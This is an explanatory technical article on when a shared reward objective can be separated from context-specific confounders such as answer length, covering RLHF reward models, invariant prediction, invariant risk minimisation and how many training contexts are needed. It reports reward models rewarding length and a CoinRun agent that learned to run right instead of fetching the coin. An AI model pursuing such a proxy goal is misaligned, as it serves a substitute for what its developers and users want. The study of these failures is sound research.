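# When a shared objective can be told apart from context-specific confounders: how many training contexts are needed, and how they must differ

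## What does it mean for a shared objective to be recoverable?

Developers who want a machine-learning system to be helpful have no formula for helpfulness, so they train it on human judgements. Each setting that supplies these judgements, such as a group of raters, a type of task or a website, is a *context* (most of the technical literature says "environment"). The *shared objective* is the part of the reward that is the same in every context. A *confounder* is a feature that correlates with reward in training but is not part of the shared objective. A system fitted to several contexts may learn either one. Theorems, mostly from statistics and causal inference, describe when the data are enough to separate them.

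The usual way to train a language model on judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. The reward model r(x, y) gives a numerical score to answer y to prompt x. Under the standard Bradley–Terry assumption, a rater prefers y to y′ with probability σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

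Length is a standard example of what can go wrong. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, fitted reward models to three sets of preferences and found that scores correlated with answer length in all three, at 0.72 for human ratings of answers to open-ended questions, 0.55 for upvotes on technical questions and 0.67 for machine-generated preferences about dialogue. They then trained models with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. These models beat the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three sets, while models trained on the learned rewards beat it in 58%, 58% and 63%. Language models judged the comparisons and may themselves favour length, so these results probably understate how much the learned rewards added.

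Newer reward models have the problem in a different form. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics questions and found a length bias in all five, but not always in the same direction. An older model favoured wordy answers. Several recent models, whose developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity, penalised it so heavily that they could rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

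Suppose raters reward helpfulness, and longer answers also score higher, by an amount that varies across contexts. Developers want a reward that depends on helpfulness and not on length.

### Why more data from one context does not help

In an extreme case, the length of every answer in a context equals its helpfulness, on a suitable scale. A reward function that measures length then gives every answer in that context the same score as one that measures helpfulness, and so does an equal mixture of the two. Even a million more answers of the same kind would not distinguish the three functions. They differ only on answers that the context never supplied, such as a long and useless one, and training a model for high reward can push it towards those answers.

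We can plot each answer as an arrow from the origin, or vector, (h, ℓ), where h is its helpfulness and ℓ is its length. A linear reward gives the answer the score a·h + b·ℓ, where a and b are fixed weights. The *span* of a set of vectors is every point one can reach by stretching, shrinking, reversing and adding them. The *rank* is the number of independent directions among them. If length always equals helpfulness, every vector lies on the same diagonal line, so the span is that line, the rank is one, and the data determine only the sum a + b. A single answer off the diagonal raises the rank to two, so the span becomes the whole plane and the data determine both weights. A *rank condition* requires enough independent directions for a unique solution.

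Helpfulness and length are rarely perfectly correlated in real answers, so data from one context will often determine both weights. Suppose the fitted weights are 1 for helpfulness and 0.6 for length. They describe how reward works in this context, but you can't tell from the data whether the 0.6 is part of the shared objective or specific to these raters. More comparisons from the same context would make the estimate more precise, but they wouldn't answer that question.

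Comparisons also leave the reward partly undetermined, even with unlimited data. The Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between two rewards, so adding a number that depends only on the prompt doesn't change any predicted preference. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, treat this as one part of a wider problem, in which many reward functions explain the same preferences whatever the sample size and a spurious feature can look just like a relevant one. The added number is harmless by itself, since it never changes which answer to a given prompt is best. Theorems about rewards therefore usually guarantee recovery only *up to a constant*, and comparisons leave one such constant for each prompt.

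### Identifiable, estimable, computable

The technical word for "recoverable in principle" is *identifiable*: the data and the stated assumptions fix the quantity uniquely, even if it takes unlimited data from each context to do so. Write M for a full description of the situation, covering the shared objective and everything peculiar to each context. Let P(M) be the distribution of data that M implies, and q(M) the part of M one wants to know. Then q is identifiable if, for any two descriptions M₁ and M₂ that satisfy the assumptions,

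P(M₁) = P(M₂) implies q(M₁) = q(M₂).

In the diagonal example, "reward is helpfulness" and "reward is length" are different objectives that imply the same data, so the objective is not identifiable. As Basse and Bojinov (2020) recount in *A general theory of identification*, the economist Tjalling Koopmans coined the term in 1949 to separate the limits that remain with infinitely many observations from the errors that come with finite samples. Basse and Bojinov's definition can be applied to part of a model without having to recover the rest. This is useful here because a developer may want the shared objective without needing an exact account of each rater group's quirks.

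An identifiable quantity can still be very hard to estimate. Suppose reward is a weighted sum of helpfulness and length, and two answers with scores of (1, 1) and (1, 1.01) both have a true reward of 1. The only weights that fit are 1 for helpfulness and 0 for length. If the second reward is misread as 1.01, an error of one per cent, the only weights that fit are 0 for helpfulness and 1 for length. Maclaren and Nicholson (2019), in *What can be estimated?*, call a problem "estimable" only if its solution exists, is unique and is stable under small changes in the data; identifiability covers uniqueness alone.

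An experiment on preference data shows how correlation between two qualities can reduce accuracy in practice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, built a reward from truthfulness and instruction-following, and varied how strongly the two correlated in the training answers. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new answers of the same kind fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on answers where the two qualities conflicted fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. They class this as a statistical difficulty, since unlimited data would still separate the two effects at 0.9, or at any correlation short of perfect.

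Computing time is a separate obstacle. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) constructed cases where the right answer is identifiable and an exhaustive search can find it from a moderate amount of data, but no fast algorithm can if a related search problem is as hard as they assume. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that merely deciding whether two contexts have a non-trivial invariant solution is NP-hard, even when all relations are linear. No algorithm can therefore settle every such case in polynomial time unless P equals NP.

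Identifiability theorems also concern functions and data, so they do not settle what a trained network represents internally.

### Two models of what a context changes

No theorem can separate the shared from the local without an assumption about how contexts differ. Two assumptions recur. In the *additive model*, the reward in context e is a shared part plus a part that belongs to the context:

rₑ(x, y) = s(x, y) + cₑ(x, y).

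Suppose the fitted weights on helpfulness and length are (1, 0.6) in context A and (1, 0.2) in context B. Subtracting B's weights from A's cancels whatever is shared and leaves (0, 0.4), which shows that the weight on length differs between the contexts and the weight on helpfulness does not. Fitting A alone could not show this, and neither could merging the two data sets before fitting. With equal numbers of similar answers from each context, the merged data would give length a weight of 0.4 and no sign that it varied.

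The subtraction does not determine the shared part. A shared part of (1, 0) fits both contexts, but so does a shared part of (1, 0.2) with an extra 0.4 for length in A only. A confounder with the same weight in every context cancels along with the shared objective, so adding contexts never reveals it. Choosing (1, 0) requires a further assumption, for instance that a direction in which contexts disagree carries no shared reward. Singhal and colleagues note that length may be legitimate to reward, because a longer answer can be more informative. If raters in every context value length a little for that reason, the assumption discards part of what they want.

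The rank of the differences between contexts also matters. Suppose we add a context C with weights (1, 0.9). Subtracting A's weights from C's leaves (0, 0.3), which lies on the same north–south line as before, so the rank of the differences stays at one. If raters also respond to a confident tone, which adds a third axis, we can't detect this from A, B and C unless their weights on tone also differ, and those differences are not proportional to their differences in length weight. A few contexts that vary along several lines can be more useful than many that vary along one. In this literature, *diversity* covers both how far the contexts differ and in how many independent directions.

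The *invariance model* starts from prediction. Some set of features predicts the target (here, the rating) by the same rule in every context, while the other features relate to it differently from one context to the next. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this into a method, invariant causal prediction. The underlying idea is older, and they trace it to work in econometrics from the 1940s: the way a variable responds to its direct causes should not change when someone interferes with other parts of the system. In linear form, leaving out a constant,

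Yₑ = γ·Xₑ + εₑ,

where Y is the target, X the list of features, and γ a list of weights that is the same in every context and is zero for all features outside some set S. The noise ε has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of the features in S. The features themselves may be distributed in any way at all.

Length can mislead here even though it plays no part in producing the rating. Let the rating equal a measured helpfulness score plus a remainder, say the care taken over an answer, which the score misses. In one context careful writers elaborate, so long answers tend to have a positive remainder; in another context careful writers cut. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, write the best linear rule in a single context as

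βₑ = γ + Σₑ⁻¹ E[Xₑεₑ],

where Σₑ is the matrix of average products of the features and E[Xₑεₑ] records how each feature goes along with the remainder. The second term is the confounding. It lowers the prediction error within that context, so a better fit there means more reliance on length.

Peters and colleagues search for S directly. Their procedure tests, for every subset of the features, whether the rule for predicting Y from that subset is the same in all contexts. It returns only the features common to every subset that passes. With a chosen error rate α, the returned list contains no false causes with probability at least 1 − α. With one context, the empty subset passes trivially, so in principle the procedure returns no features. Adding contexts can lengthen the list of identifiable causes but cannot shorten it.

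Testing subsets presupposes that objective and confounder arrive as separate columns of data. In an image or a paragraph they usually arrive as *mixed features*, blended so that neither can be read off a single coordinate. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore replaced the subset with a representation Φ, any function that extracts features from the raw input. A rule w applied to Φ(X) is an *invariant predictor* if the same w is the best possible rule on those features in every context at once. Their small example has a cause X₁ with variance σ², a target Y equal to X₁ plus noise of the same variance, and a by-product X₂ equal to Y plus noise of variance 1. Two contexts differ only in σ². The best linear weights are:

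| Features in the regression | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the rule that uses X₁ alone is the same in both contexts. It is also the least accurate of the three in each, so a method that minimises error on the merged data will put most of the weight on X₂. For the same reason, Arjovsky and colleagues object to routinely shuffling data from different sources, which destroys the record of what varied between them.

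However, invariance selects one answer only when combined with a second criterion, such as accuracy or minimality. A rule that uses no features and always predicts the average is also invariant here. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, shows that the set of direct causes of Y stays invariant when we add any feature that is not a consequence of Y. If the contexts vary enough, the direct causes are the smallest invariant set.

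The additive and invariance models are easy to confuse, but they describe the role of length differently. In the additive model, raters reward length itself, more in some contexts than in others. The process that produces the rating therefore changes with context, which invariant causal prediction rules out, and in general no fixed rule will predict the rating from helpfulness alone. In the invariance model, that process stays the same and only the correlation between length and quality changes. The correlations of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 are compatible with either model, because a correlation depends both on how raters treat length and on how length is related to quality in the answers they saw.

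## Which confounders can no number of contexts remove?

In the additive model, the data depend only on the sum of the shared part and each context's local part. More contexts therefore can't settle how to divide it. Take any function k of the prompt and the answer, add it to the shared part, and subtract it from the local part of every context:

s′(x, y) = s(x, y) + k(x, y)

c′ₑ(x, y) = cₑ(x, y) − k(x, y).

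In every context, s′ + c′ₑ equals s + cₑ, so all ratings, comparisons and demonstrations fit as well as before. But the shared objective has changed from s to s′, so it is not identifiable. Adding more contexts does not help, because k cancels in each of them.

Suppose length has a weight of 0.3 in context A and 0.5 in context B. Each row of this table fits the data equally well:

| Shared weight on length | Local weight in A | Local weight in B |
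|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

If two answers are equally helpful and one is a unit longer, all three rows imply that raters in A choose the longer one 57% of the time and raters in B 62% of the time. The data determine the 0.2 difference in length weight between the contexts, but not the shared weight. The same is true of helpfulness. If its weight is 1 in both contexts, the data are consistent with a shared weight of 0 and a local weight of 1 in each. Few people would believe that, but their reason would come from outside the data.

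### What raters' votes determine

A narrower model of the local part reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) treats each rater as a context. All raters share one reward, and each adds a personal bonus to any answer with a declared attribute, such as being long. The function k then shrinks to a single number c, which we can add to the shared reward of every long answer and subtract from every rater's bonus.

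They prove that the votes leave nothing else undetermined, except changes that affect both answers in a compared pair equally. Suppose two descriptions predict the same votes, and take a pair in which only one answer is long. If the reward gap changes from one description to the other, each rater's bonus must change by an amount that cancels it. The reward gap is the same for all raters, so the bonus must change by the same amount for everyone who judged that pair. If chains of such pairs link all the raters, the amount is the same for all of them. The votes therefore determine every difference between raters' bonuses but not the average bonus.

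The undetermined number can greatly affect the trained model. If training penalizes drift from the starting model with strength β, moving c from the bonuses into the reward multiplies the trained model's odds of giving a long answer rather than an otherwise identical short one by e^(c/β). If c is 0.3 and β is 0.1, the odds rise about twentyfold.

Ferrara and colleagues also tested a bias that raters share. They simulated 60 raters in three classes, and on average every class favoured answers signed with a woman's name. Their smaller starting model signed with a woman's name 49.8% of the time. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, raised the rate to 96.4%. Group-DRO, which reweights groups of raters during training, still ended at 92.7% because the groups shared the bias. BA-DPO, which fits the bonuses together with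 the language model, ended at about 55%.

BA-DPO's result depended on its starting point as well as the votes. Training began with an even-handed model and all bonuses at zero. It then put most of the shared preference into the bonuses and little into the model. If the starting model had favoured one group of names, the same procedure would have preserved that bias. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of reference point a normative decision.

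Real raters may not disagree enough to expose a confounder. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each person's reward into a population part and a personal deviation. On data from 200 people, removing every deviation changed accuracy on new comparisons by −0.0007, which is within noise. The method recovered strong individual preferences that the researchers had planted in other data, though it could have missed weaker ones. If these raters all prefer longer responses, a developer won't find that confounder by looking at where they disagree.

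### The same limit for invariant prediction

In the invariance model, a confounder normally reveals itself because its relation to the rating changes between contexts. Zhou and colleagues prove what happens if it never changes. In their set-up, the rating Y is a weighted sum of the invariant features plus noise, and the confounding features are

Xₑ = μₑY + ηₑ,

where μₑ is the link to the rating in context e and ηₑ is independent noise. Everything except μₑ has the same distribution in every context. Their Corollary 4.7 states that if μₑ is also the same everywhere, the invariant features are unidentifiable at any sample size.

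When the links are equal, the features and the rating have the same joint distribution in every context, so any choice of features predicts the rating by the same rule in each one. Zhou and colleagues score each choice by its *invariance gap*, the largest divergence between contexts in the distribution of the rating given those features. The gap is zero for the right features, for the confounder alone and for any mixture of them, so no test that compares contexts can rule out the confounder.

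"Unidentifiable" has a narrower meaning here than in the shift argument. Zhou and colleagues call the invariant features identifiable if no other choice of the same dimension has a gap of zero. Someone who also knew, say, the exact variances of the features might be able to separate them from the confounder, but they could do this with one context, and more copies of it would not help.

Requiring accuracy as well as invariance makes the outcome worse. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, X₁ causes Y and X₂ is a by-product of Y. Suppose the variance σ² is 10 in both contexts, instead of 10 in one and 20 in the other as in the original. Regressing Y on X₁ alone, X₂ alone or both is then invariant, with mean squared errors of 10, 0.95 and 0.91. The most accurate invariant rule therefore uses both features and gives the by-product a weight of 0.91.

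A confounder can escape detection only if the best rule for predicting from it stays constant. It isn't enough that the process producing it stays constant. In the original version of the example, X₂ arises from Y in the same way in both contexts, but its weight still moves from 0.95 to 0.98 because the variance of the cause changed. Fan and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Call a set of features S confounded if its correlations with the noise, added up over contexts, are not all zero. Every confounded set must then satisfy

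β(e, S) ≠ β(e′, S) for some pair of contexts e and e′,

where β(e, S) is the best linear rule for predicting Y from S in context e. They describe the condition as minimal for methods that use only linear information. One confounded set with the same best rule everywhere violates it. In their illustration, 60% of camels stand on sand in one set of photographs and 90% in another, which suggests that sand is a poor guide to what a camel is. If the figure were 90% in both, and nothing else differed, sand would look as dependable as the shape of the animal's back.

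### A constant bonus and a perfect coincidence

Contexts can fail to expose length as a confounder for two quite different reasons, and only one of them has a remedy in more varied data. (Confounders that vary weakly or in too few directions are a separate problem, as are rewards for things an agent cannot influence.)

Raters may give length a *constant bonus*, the same in every context. Suppose they give helpfulness a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.3, and answers vary freely in both. The data then determine the whole reward function, including the rating a long and useless answer would get. But they don't show whether the 0.3 belongs in the objective, and neither would more judgements from people with the same taste.

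Length may instead *coincide perfectly* with helpfulness, as in the diagonal example, but in every context. Nobody can then predict how raters would judge a long, useless answer. A single context with such an answer, correctly rated, would be enough to tell the two apart.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for the coin. Training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" coincided perfectly and earned exactly the same reward. The levels differed in many ways, but none of the differences separated the two goals. When they tested the agent with the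 coin in random places, it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Since the agent often passes the coin as it moves through a level, counting coins can overstate how well it learned the goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a simple program that kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%. They attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards.

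More than two goals coincided in the training levels. Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the wall at the end of the level, and it did so in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. The part of the agent that estimated future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The part that chose actions had apparently learned to move right, while the part that estimated reward had learned to value the wall. These were small networks trained from scratch, so the experiment is better evidence that the data were ambiguous than of which goal a current language model would learn.

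The amount of separating data needed differed between games. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization*, a separate paper from 2022, an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to find coins anywhere. But in a maze game where the reward was cheese near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to widen the region containing the cheese considerably before the agent stopped relying on location.

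Examples that separate the true goal from a substitute can make the goal identifiable and still have little effect on training if they are rare. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) suppose that a fraction α of levels separate the two goals and that the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the substitute perfectly does as well as possible on all the other levels, so it loses at most α on average. If training accepts any agent that scores within ε of the best possible average, it can accept this one whenever α is no larger than ε. They propose letting an adversary choose the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, which makes separating levels common in training.

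This remedy works only if the rewards on the separating levels are correct. A game can provide correct rewards because its program tracks the coin's position. But raters who like length may reward a long answer even when it is useless. With such answers in the training data, length and helpfulness would no longer coincide, but the raters would still add the same bonus for length in every context.

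Armstrong and colleagues separated the two goals with a single human choice. Their algorithm took unlabelled images from 50 levels in which the coin had been moved and produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for going right. After a person chose the coin reward, the agent trained further on it and got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that maximised the average of the two rewards got it in 65.42%. One choice was enough because the algorithm had already reduced the possibilities to two. The algorithm is proprietary, so it is hard to judge how often it could narrow them down this far elsewhere.

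### Assumptions that break the tie

For a constant bonus, developers need an assumption from outside the data. The table shows the shared weight on length implied by several common assumptions, first when the weights in the two contexts are 0.3 and 0.5, and then when both are 0.3.

| Assumption | Shared weight if A has 0.3 and B has 0.5 | Shared weight if both have 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A has no length bias | 0.3 | 0.3 |
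| Local biases average to zero | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| A's length bias is 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Most local biases are exactly zero | 0.3 or 0.5 | 0.3 |
| A weight that varies is wholly local | 0 | 0.3 |

If context A has no confounder, its reward is the shared objective, and A alone identifies it. Other contexts are needed only for kinds of answer that A lacks. Ferrara and colleagues suggest a version of this in which a small set of judgements from raters known to be unbiased would determine the average bonus. If A is wrongly assumed to have no confounder, its entire bias enters the estimate of the shared objective, and adding contexts does not reduce it.

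Statisticians often assume that **confounders average to zero** when they fit a common effect together with group effects. *Functional Additive Mixed Models* (2012) contains the shift argument for curves that change over time, and removes the ambiguity by requiring the group effects to sum to zero at every moment. *Conditional Inference for Multivariate Generalised Linear Mixed Models* (2021) imposes a similar constraint on its effects. The assumption is harmless if "shared" just means "average", but if it means "what developers should want", the error equals the average bias. The answer also depends on which contexts are in the sample. For example, adding one with a length weight of 0.9 would move the shared weight from 0.4 to about 0.57.

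Length bias probably does not average to zero. Ferrara and colleagues analysed 30,847 judgements by 227 real raters. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, raters preferred the longer one about 73% of the time. Some of that preference may reflect better content, but assuming an average bias of zero means attributing all of it to quality.

If developers know the bias in one context, they can subtract it to recover the shared weight. Any error in their figure shifts the result by the same amount, so subtracting 0.3 when the true bias is 0.1 makes the shared weight 0.2 too low. If they have figures for two contexts, they can partly check them, because the data show that the two biases differ by 0.2. This check can't detect an error that is the same in both figures.

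A correction of fixed size carries a similar risk. Ferrara and colleagues tried R-DPO, which uses a length penalty whose strength the developer sets in advance. It removed 77% to 89% of the extra length that DPO added. However, the resulting models predicted raters' votes less well on pairs that differed in length than on other pairs, which Ferrara and colleagues interpret as a bias towards short answers.

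**Sparsity.** One can also assume that most local weights are exactly zero, and choose the split with the fewest or smallest deviations. The *data shared lasso* does this with a penalty. As *Pretraining and the Lasso* (2024) presents it, the method minimises the squared prediction error plus

λ(‖β‖₁ + Σₑ rₑ‖Δₑ‖₁),

where β holds the shared weights, Δₑ holds the deviations in context e, and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. The number λ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and rₑ sets how costly deviations are compared with shared weights.

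If r is the same in both contexts and the fitted weights are held at 0.3 and 0.5, the method chooses the shared weight m that minimises |m| + r(|0.3 − m| + |0.5 − m|). This makes m 0 when r is below one half and 0.3 when r is above it. At exactly one half, every value from 0 to 0.3 is equally good. *Data Shared Neighbourhood Selection for multi-condition network inference* (2026) gives the general threshold as 1/K for K contexts. The shared weight therefore depends on r, which the analyst picks, and *Sparse estimation for case-control studies with multiple subtypes of cases* (2019) describes each setting as a different "definition" of the global parameter.

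With squared penalties, which Eldagla and colleagues use, the shared weight also depends on the relative sizes of the penalties. For the same fitted weights, equal penalties on the population part and the average squared deviation would give a shared weight on length of 0.2. Tripling the penalty on deviations would raise it to 0.3.

Sparsity works worst on a bias that every context shares. If length has a weight of 0.3 in each of a hundred contexts, one shared weight is much sparser than a hundred identical local ones. Some methods have an explicit rule for this. *A Bayesian Approach to Joint Estimation of Multiple Graphical Models* (2019) estimates networks of related variables in several groups, and assigns any connection found in every group to the component common to all of them. Such a rule puts a constant confounder in the shared objective, and each further context with the same bias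 strengthens the case for leaving it there.

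## How many contexts does the linear case need?

When confounders do vary between contexts, the number of contexts needed depends on how many independent directions they vary in. The additive model shows why. Describe each answer by a list of measured features, which may blend helpfulness and the confounders in any proportion. Let θₑ be the weights on these features that explain the rewards in context e, and suppose that

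θₑ = s + C·aₑ.

Here s is the shared objective, the K columns of the matrix C are the confounder directions, and the list aₑ gives the strength of each direction in context e. Subtracting the weights of context 1 cancels s:

θₑ − θ₁ = C·(aₑ − a₁).

Every difference between two contexts lies in the span of the K confounder directions, and K independent differences span the same space. Since n contexts give at most n − 1 independent differences, spanning all K directions takes at least K + 1 contexts.

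Contexts A and B from before have weights of (1, 0.6) and (1, 0.2) on helpfulness and length. If we can measure only the sum u = h + ℓ and the difference v = h − ℓ, the weights become (0.8, 0.2) in A and (0.6, 0.4) in B. Both weights change between contexts, so neither feature looks like a shared objective. But subtracting B's weights from A's gives (0.2, −0.2), which is a multiple of u − v, or 2ℓ. Subtracting the weights therefore recovers the length direction, even though neither u nor v measures length alone.

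We can then remove that direction by *projection*, which subtracts from each list of weights whatever part lies along it. A loses (0.3, −0.3) and B loses (0.1, −0.1). Both end up at (0.5, 0.5), and half of u plus half of v is exactly h. In general the projection is the matrix

P = I − C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ,

which depends only on the span of the confounder directions. Since PC = 0, every context gives the same result, Pθₑ = Ps.

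That result is Ps rather than s, so projection also deletes any part of the objective that lies in the confounder directions, such as a legitimate weight on length. The error can be worse when a confounder blends several features. Suppose the shared objective is pure helpfulness, (1, 0), but raters differ in how much they like elaboration, which is 0.6 parts helpfulness and 0.8 parts length, or (0.6, 0.8). Projecting out that direction leaves (0.64, −0.48), which penalises length even though nobody in the example dislikes it.

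The projected reward still gives the true difference between two answers that contain the same amount of elaboration, because the local parts cancel. For other pairs, the result depends on the units of measurement, because rescaling length changes which directions count as perpendicular to elaboration. The data therefore determine the shared objective only for comparisons between answers with equal confounders.

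### Linear general position

The invariance model has no local weights to subtract, so counting the contexts requires a different argument. Arjovsky and colleagues give one for features that are observed only as a mixture. The rating is Y = γ·Z₁ + ε, where Z₁ contains the hidden objective features and ε is noise. Other hidden features, Z₂, may correlate with Z₁ and ε in any way. The learner observes only X = S(Z₁, Z₂), where the matrix S mixes the two groups, and looks for a linear representation Φ that supports an invariant predictor.

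Their count uses two numbers. The number of measured features is d, and r is the rank of Φ, which is how many independent features the representation keeps. If there are more than

d − r + d/r

contexts in *linear general position*, any such predictor that is invariant across the training contexts is also invariant across every other context the model allows. Linear general position means that for every non-zero vector x, the vectors

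qₑ = Σₑx − E[Xₑεₑ],

one for each context, together span more than d − r dimensions. As before, Σₑ is the matrix of average products of the features.

Let x be the learned weights minus the correct ones. Then qₑ is, up to a factor of two, the gradient of the squared error in context e, and shows how that context's data would change the weights. The learned rule can be the best one on top of Φ in context e only if Φ discards qₑ, meaning Φqₑ = 0. A representation of rank r discards d − r dimensions. If the vectors qₑ span more than d − r dimensions, Φ cannot discard them all, so no wrong set of weights is invariant.

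The term d/r comes from counting. Any wrong rule must be constructed from the d free numbers in x. Fitting m vectors, one per context, into d − r dimensions imposes r(m − d + r) conditions. When m exceeds d − r + d/r, the conditions outnumber the free numbers, and a wrong rule generally does not exist.

The paper is inconsistent about the boundary case. Its definition of linear general position requires "more than" d − r + d/r contexts, while its theorem requires only "at least" that many. With ten features and a representation of rank five, the formula gives 7, so the definition requires eight contexts and the theorem allows seven. The counting argument supports eight, because seven contexts give ten conditions on ten free numbers, and isolated wrong rules can still satisfy them all.

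Arjovsky and colleagues prove that almost all sets of covariance matrices satisfy the condition, so matrices drawn at random from a continuous distribution would fail it with probability zero. But real contexts are not drawn this way. For example, two random halves of one data set have the same distribution, so the second adds nothing to the first. Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can make the halves differ, but it can also destroy the invariance the method relies on.

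They call their count pessimistic. They tested *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which searches for the invariant predictor with the lowest average error, on simulated data with ten objective and ten confounder dimensions. For a representation of rank ten, the formula requires thirteen contexts. With only three, IRM usually recovered the weights far more accurately than ordinary training on the merged data. They suspect that in such problems no representation containing the confounders can be invariant across even two different contexts.

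### How a confounder survives when contexts are too few

A sufficient number of contexts may be more than are needed. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives an exact threshold for a simpler problem. The label y is +1 or −1, for example +1 if a rater approves of an answer and −1 if not. Given the label, the objective features are normally distributed with mean y·μ_c and the same variance in every context. The K confounder features are normally distributed with mean y·μₑ and variance σₑ² in every direction, and both μₑ and σₑ² may change with the context. The learner sees a linear mixture of all the features.

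With more than K contexts that satisfy mild conditions, every linear invariant predictor except the trivial zero rule puts no weight on the confounders. If there are K contexts or fewer and their means μₑ are linearly independent, some predictor that uses the confounders is invariant across the training contexts and has a lower error than the best rule that uses only the objective features. IRM selects the invariant predictor with the lowest error, so in this case its optimum relies on confounders.

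The proof constructs a direction p in the space of confounders that looks the same from every context. It chooses p to have length one and to satisfy

p·μₑ = σₑ²·t

in every context, with the same number t each time. Each context contributes one equation, and p has K unknown entries, so with K or fewer independent means a solution always exists. Now use the single feature p·z, where z is the list of confounders. Given the label, its mean is y·σₑ²·t and its variance is σₑ². The best weight for telling two such normal distributions apart is twice the mean divided by the variance, which is 2t. The variance has cancelled, so the best weight is the same in every context. A predictor that adds p·z to the objective features is therefore invariant, and it is more accurate because it has more information about the label.

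Suppose there are two confounders, length and a confident tone, each with variance 1 in every context. In context A, approval goes along with length only, so the mean is (1, 0). In context B, it goes along with tone only, so the mean is (0, 1). The best weights on the two confounders change from (2, 0) in A to (0, 2) in B, but p = (1, 1)/√2 still satisfies the equation in both contexts, with t = 1/√2. For approved answers, the sum of length and tone has mean 1 and variance 2 in both contexts, so its best weight is 1 in each.

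Suppose also that approval and disapproval are equally likely, and that helpfulness is a single feature with mean y and variance 1. A rule based on helpfulness alone is right 84% of the time in every context. The table shows how often the rule is right when it also uses the sum of length and tone, with weight 1.

| Mean of (length, tone) for approved answers | Best weight on the sum | Accuracy of the rule that uses the sum |
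|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 89% |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 89% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 89% |
| (2, −1) | 1 | 89% |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 79% |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 66% |

A third context at (0.5, 0.5) changes nothing, because it lies on the line through the first two. A context at (2, −1) is much further away, but it also changes nothing because it is on the same line. A context at (1, −1) is off the line, and the best weight on the sum there is 0, so the rule is no longer invariant. No other direction satisfies all three equations, so only rules without confounders remain. A context at (0.51, 0.5) would also be enough in principle, but the best weight there is 1.01 instead of 1, and detecting that difference would take a very large sample.

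The last row shows what happens when training uses only contexts A and B. The rule with the sum beats the rule without it by five percentage points and passes every test of invariance, but its accuracy drops to 66% in a new context where raters dislike long answers.

A surviving confounder can even predict better than the objective. In the example, length and tone alone predict approval correctly 76% of the time. If approved answers were only half as far above average in helpfulness, helpfulness alone would do so 69% of the time. Rosenfeld and colleagues give general conditions under which a predictor that uses only confounders is invariant in training and outperforms the best rule that uses only the objective. These conditions are easier to meet when there are few contexts relative to the number of confounder dimensions.

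The other half of the theorem follows from the same subtraction as in the additive model, at least when the variances are equal. The representation has the form Az_c + Bz, where z_c holds the objective features. If the best weights on it are the same in every context, Bμₑ must be too, so B(μₑ − μ₁) = 0 for every context e. If K of the differences μₑ − μ₁ are linearly independent, B must be zero. The published theorem also requires a condition on the variances that fails when they are equal, but this argument does not need it.

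Zhou and colleagues reach K + 1 for continuous ratings as well. They collect the differences between the contexts' confounder links in one matrix and require it to have rank K. Since its rank is at most the number of contexts minus one, this takes at least K + 1 contexts. The rank condition is sufficient, and they note that fewer contexts may be enough when the confounders vary in a more structured way.

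For five objective and five confounder dimensions, Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold is six contexts, while the older general-position formula, with d = 10 and r = 5, gives eight. (Their comparison restates the older formula as more than K plus the ratio of confounder to objective dimensions, which drops a 1 and would give seven.) The gap grows if the same ten hidden dimensions are spread over many measured features. With 1,000 features, the older formula gives 1,196 contexts, and the newer threshold is still six. The older theorem also assumes a representation of rank r without showing that training will produce one.

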